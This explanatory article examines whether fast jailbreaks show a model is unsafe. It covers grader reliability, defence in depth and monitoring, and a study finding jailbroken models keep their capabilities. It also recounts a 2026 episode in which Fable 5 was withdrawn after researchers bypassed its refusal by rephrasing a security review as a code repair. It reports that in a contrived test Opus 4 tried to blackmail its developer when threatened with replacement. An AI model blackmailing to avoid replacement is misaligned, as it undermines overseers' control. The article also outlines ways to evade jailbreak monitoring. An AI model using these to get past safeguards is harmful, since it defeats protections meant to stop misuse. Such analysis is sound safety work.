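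These prices are for a low-effort attacker with an automated toolkit, almost the opposite of Pliny. FAR.AI says expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It also deliberately left some attacks out of its tests, so someone like Pliny could still jailbreak a model that withstood those tests.

### Who decides that a jailbreak worked?

All these figures depend on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two automated graders scored the same outputs. One gave a success rate of 0.044, about fifteen times the other's 0.003. Switching graders could therefore make a model look far more robust even if its safeguards hadn't improved.

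Checking graders against human judgments helps, but errors remain. When FAR.AI did this, its grader had missed 21 of the 85 Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that humans counted as successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 87 that humans rejected, according to *AI Security Leaderboard*. Missed jailbreaks make a model look safer than it is, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may cost less to break than the published price suggests.

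Pliny and the people who see the screenshots are the only judges of most of Pliny's jailbreaks. For Fable 5, the company that made the model also judged the jailbreak and had access to the logs, but it was not independent.

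## Does a fast jailbreak show that a model is unsafe?

A fast jailbreak shows that someone got past at least one safeguard. Whether the model is unsafe depends on what other barriers would keep that person from causing real harm, and most arguments about Pliny's jailbreaks are about those barriers.

### Can the developer enforce its own rules?

The simplest argument against the developer is that it wrote a rule and told the public that its model would follow it, but one person got the model to break it within hours. If the developer can't enforce its rule about drug recipes, there seems little reason to trust its rule about nerve agents.

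Mowshowitz accepts that Pliny will always get through but doesn't think this makes the safeguards pointless. Claude Opus 4 used defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to defeat or evade all of them. Besides the classifiers, Mowshowitz lists bug bounties, offline monitoring, frequent patches and a search for suspicious patterns across whole conversations. Anthropic described much the same plan for Fable 5 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, keep any other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attackers through monitoring. To make the monitoring possible, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

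Monitoring could catch a weapons project even if single jailbreaks are easy. Suppose the project needs 50 dangerous answers, and each request has a 5% chance of alerting the developer. Any one request will probably go unnoticed, so a screenshot of a single jailbreak is easy to get, but the chance that all 50 go unnoticed is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

The calculation assumes that every request carries its own risk, which a universal jailbreak could change. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reported that after an opening trick got past the input filter on Opus 4, "none of our subsequent queries got flagged". If the risk per request falls to almost nothing, asking 50 questions is hardly riskier than asking one. (The protections didn't cover FAR.AI's chemical weapon example, so the filter's silence may have a duller explanation.)

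An attacker could also use a different narrow jailbreak for each step and switch whenever one stopped working. One critic of Anthropic made this point after the company withdrew Fable 5, adding that outsiders had mostly searched for universal jailbreaks and that no independent party had certified that the layers work together. This is a fair complaint. Mowshowitz himself worried that the defences were "not that robust", though he thought they would probably be enough for now. A quick jailbreak is good evidence against a promise that nobody will get through, but poor evidence about the later layers, because the public can't see how often monitoring catches a real attacker.

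### Does it matter if the answer was already public?

Much of what Pliny extracts is available elsewhere. Uplift is the help a model gives a malicious user beyond what other sources provide, so it is close to zero for a recipe that can also be found in a library. Anthropic relied partly on this argument when it disputed Pliny's claim about Fable 5.

People usually reply that the harmless answer is only an example, and that the same method might produce information that no library has. That would require the jailbroken model to remain capable enough to help, and the method to get past whatever safeguards cover the more dangerous subject.

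Earlier researchers had found that complicated jailbreaks make a model worse at its task, a loss they called the jailbreak tax. This gave developers some reason to hope that jailbroken models would be less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), four Anthropic researchers tested whether the tax holds for stronger models. They collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, testers at the UK and US government institutes, and academic papers. They applied these to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and asked multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks as a proxy for harmful biological capability. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, since a real attacker would do the same.

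The researchers measured the loss relative to the model's normal accuracy, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as it could. The gap is partly because weaker models often couldn't follow the more elaborate jailbreaks, so they never properly attempted the question. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to cause a meaningful loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe.

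The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Averaged over all the models, the performance loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost about 40% of its performance when jailbroken. A weapons project is presumably more like the long task than like a quiz. But averages offer defenders little reassurance if attackers can choose the best method, and the strongest attack in the study, an automated one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

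Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the jailbreaks could get 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers on the three models that Anthropic protects with them. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92–100% of the requests through. A few other methods did fairly well but usually reduced the model's capabilities more, and most got almost nothing through. So a method can preserve the model's capabilities and still fail on harmful biology requests.

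Anthropic already had these jailbreaks when it tested them against its latest classifier, so a new method from Pliny might do better. Still, the results suggest treating the two kinds of safeguard differently. A bypass that works on a drug recipe may well work on something more harmful if the model has only its safety training, but if a classifier guards the more harmful subject, someone has to show that the bypass works there too.

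### How much protection does rarity give?

Few users could do what Pliny does, but they may not need to, because Pliny publishes many of the methods and anyone can paste them in. Serious attackers could also hire someone skilled or use automated tools. FAR.AI used such tools to find universal jailbreaks of two leading models for under $300 each.

Copying public jailbreaks works less well against the best-defended systems. For example, 30 of them failed on Fable 5. An attacker probably has to do original work to jailbreak a system like that, so it matters how much work would deter a serious attacker.

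Critics and defenders of Anthropic argued about this online in 2026, after an adviser on the company's safety policy called its models' robustness to jailbreaks a partial success. One critic replied that roughly ten hours of effort would jailbreak almost any model, a tiny fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. On this view, jailbreak resistance is at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building one.

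The critic meant jailbreaks for a single question and accepted that nobody had published an easy universal one. If universal jailbreaks were easy, the critic reasoned, somebody would publish one and everybody else would need almost no effort. Without one, an attacker who needed answers to 100 questions and took ten hours to unlock each would spend 1,000 hours on jailbreaking alone, or about half a working year. In practice, the later ones would probably go faster.

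The first objection was that FAR.AI's chemical weapon example, which the critic had cited, was weak evidence about protections that covered only biology. The critic conceded that they might be wrong. But FAR.AI later spent 40 person-hours on the biological filters, which is still only a week's work, so the correction weakens the critic's example more than their conclusion.

Another participant argued that the number of attempts matters more than the hours. Someone who spends ten hours looking for a jailbreak sends many suspicious requests, and each one gives the developer a chance to notice. This is a better objection, but it depends on the developer connecting attempts that an attacker may spread across several accounts. It doesn't apply to a model with public weights, such as gpt-oss, because an attacker can practise on a private copy that nobody monitors.

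An attacker also has to know whether the answer is right. A non-expert might collect half a dozen plausible procedures, most of which would fail or explode, and have no way to choose between them. Someone in the discussion asked Pliny directly about getting around the classifiers. Pliny seemed to think the resulting example counted as a success, but the person who asked was not fully confident that it did.

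The critic is probably right about an organised group with a laboratory and some money, which would hardly be slowed by 40 hours of extra work. Novices are in a much worse position because they are less skilled at jailbreaking and less able to check the answers, and they are the people these protections were mainly meant to stop.

### Pliny's answer

Pliny doesn't think guardrails make models safe. According to the show notes for Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator, John V, guardrails are "security theater" that punishes capability and does nothing for real safety. Pliny also thinks locking down a leading model is futile when open-source models are close behind, and that the real safety work happens in "meatspace", the physical world.

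On this view, a fast jailbreak doesn't make a model less safe, because the guardrails it bypasses never protected anyone. This view suits someone who breaks guardrails for a living, but it has some merit. A person with a recipe for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and governments can control some of those without restricting language models.

"Nothing" is too strong, though. If open models are a few months behind, a guardrail that holds gives defenders a few months to fix software before attackers get equally good tools. According to the show notes, Pliny also predicted how attackers would use a jailbroken Claude for real-world attacks, 11 months before Anthropic disclosed such a case. If so, jailbreaks have already helped real attackers, and a guardrail that stopped them would have been useful.

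Pliny also objects to how companies run their tests. The podcast's notes say that Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic bounty and mention interface bugs, faulty judging, changed requirements and a demand that the data be public. Pliny's absence from the list of winners in Anthropic's 2025 challenge is therefore less likely to mean that Pliny tried and failed to break the classifiers.

### What a jailbreak does not test

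So far "unsafe" has meant that a malicious person could use the model to cause harm. People who worry about AI often mean instead that the model might pursue harmful goals without anyone asking it to.

Anthropic tests for misalignment separately from jailbreak resistance. In its alignment assessment of Opus 4, it looked for hidden goals, deception, attempts to sabotage safeguards and similar behaviour. In one contrived scenario, the testers threatened Opus 4 with replacement and left it with blackmail material and no other options, and it tried to blackmail the developer. Thezvi adds that OpenAI's o3 does the same with far less provocation. The testers weren't trying to get past a refusal, and timing how long Pliny takes to jailbreak Opus 4 would never have revealed the blackmail.

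The speed of a jailbreak does not establish whether a model has harmful aims. A model without such aims might still obey anybody who asks cleverly enough, in which case Pliny would break it in minutes. Another model might refuse every dangerous request, and so do very well on Pliny's test, while quietly sabotaging its developer's research. A very fast jailbreak might suggest that a company is careless generally, but this is a guess about the company and is little evidence about the model's goals.

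### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government treated a jailbreak as sufficient reason to take a model away from the public. Reporters and Anthropic both trace the government's action to a finding by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and not to the disputed break of Fable 5 that Pliny had announced on 10 June.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its report, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic said the government called the company at 1 pm Eastern on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details.

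The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It barred foreign nationals from both models without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. This seems to have been the intention. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model couldn't be available.

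Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems. It refused, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control. Anthropic later went slightly further than her account, saying that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

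Anthropic responded that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no real uplift. It found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

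David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, made the administration's case on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could promote Mythos as a cyberweapon and then call a jailbreak of a cyberweapon anything but serious. A person close to Anthropic disputed that the government had ever offered to work with the company, and described only a 90-minute deadline.

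Mowshowitz thought the order was absurd. He argued that there was no jailbreak, because repairing insecure code is what a coding model is for. He also addressed the best argument for the other side, which compares Fable 5 to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. On this argument, the escape matters even though the damage was trivial. Some of his readers agreed, arguing that a classifier can't tell whether a software flaw is already known, so a method that gets Fable 5 to find old flaws might also get it to find new ones. One thought that Anthropic had not shown its safeguards to be reliable enough and that companies should have to prove their models safe.

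The readers have a point. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers gained nothing special from Fable 5 on the code they chose, but not what the same approach would have produced on code that only a Mythos-class model can crack. The ordinary first result is therefore not very reassuring to anyone worried about what else the safeguard is meant to block. An administration official made a related distinction to Axios, saying that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set.

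Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that could settle this. It would use real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the code, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's method and others using the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the method would give no uplift. This test would be far more useful than another screenshot or more debate about whether the first one counts.

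But he goes too far in saying there was no jailbreak. Fable 5 refused a task in one form and did much the same work in another, and Anthropic later called this a method of bypassing the safeguards. It was a narrow jailbreak of something the company blocked mainly as a precaution. The government had little reason to be shocked by it, because the system card published three days earlier had already reported that the UK AI Security Institute could get answers to single cyberattack requests within hours, which is arguably worse.

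Mowshowitz also blamed Anthropic for part of the outcome. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, he argued that the company should have taken the model down when asked, however foolish the request, and kept arguing afterwards. He wanted to set a precedent in case the government might one day be right and the company wrong.

He also noticed that nobody had made clear whether the government wanted Anthropic to block Amazon's particular method, which was probably easy, or to guarantee that nobody would ever find another, which was probably impossible. Anthropic eventually trained a classifier against that method, although this meant blocking more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic still said that people would find more jailbreaks.

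Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards. It also brought Amazon and others into drafting its severity scale, so that officials would have some agreed basis for deciding when to act. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.
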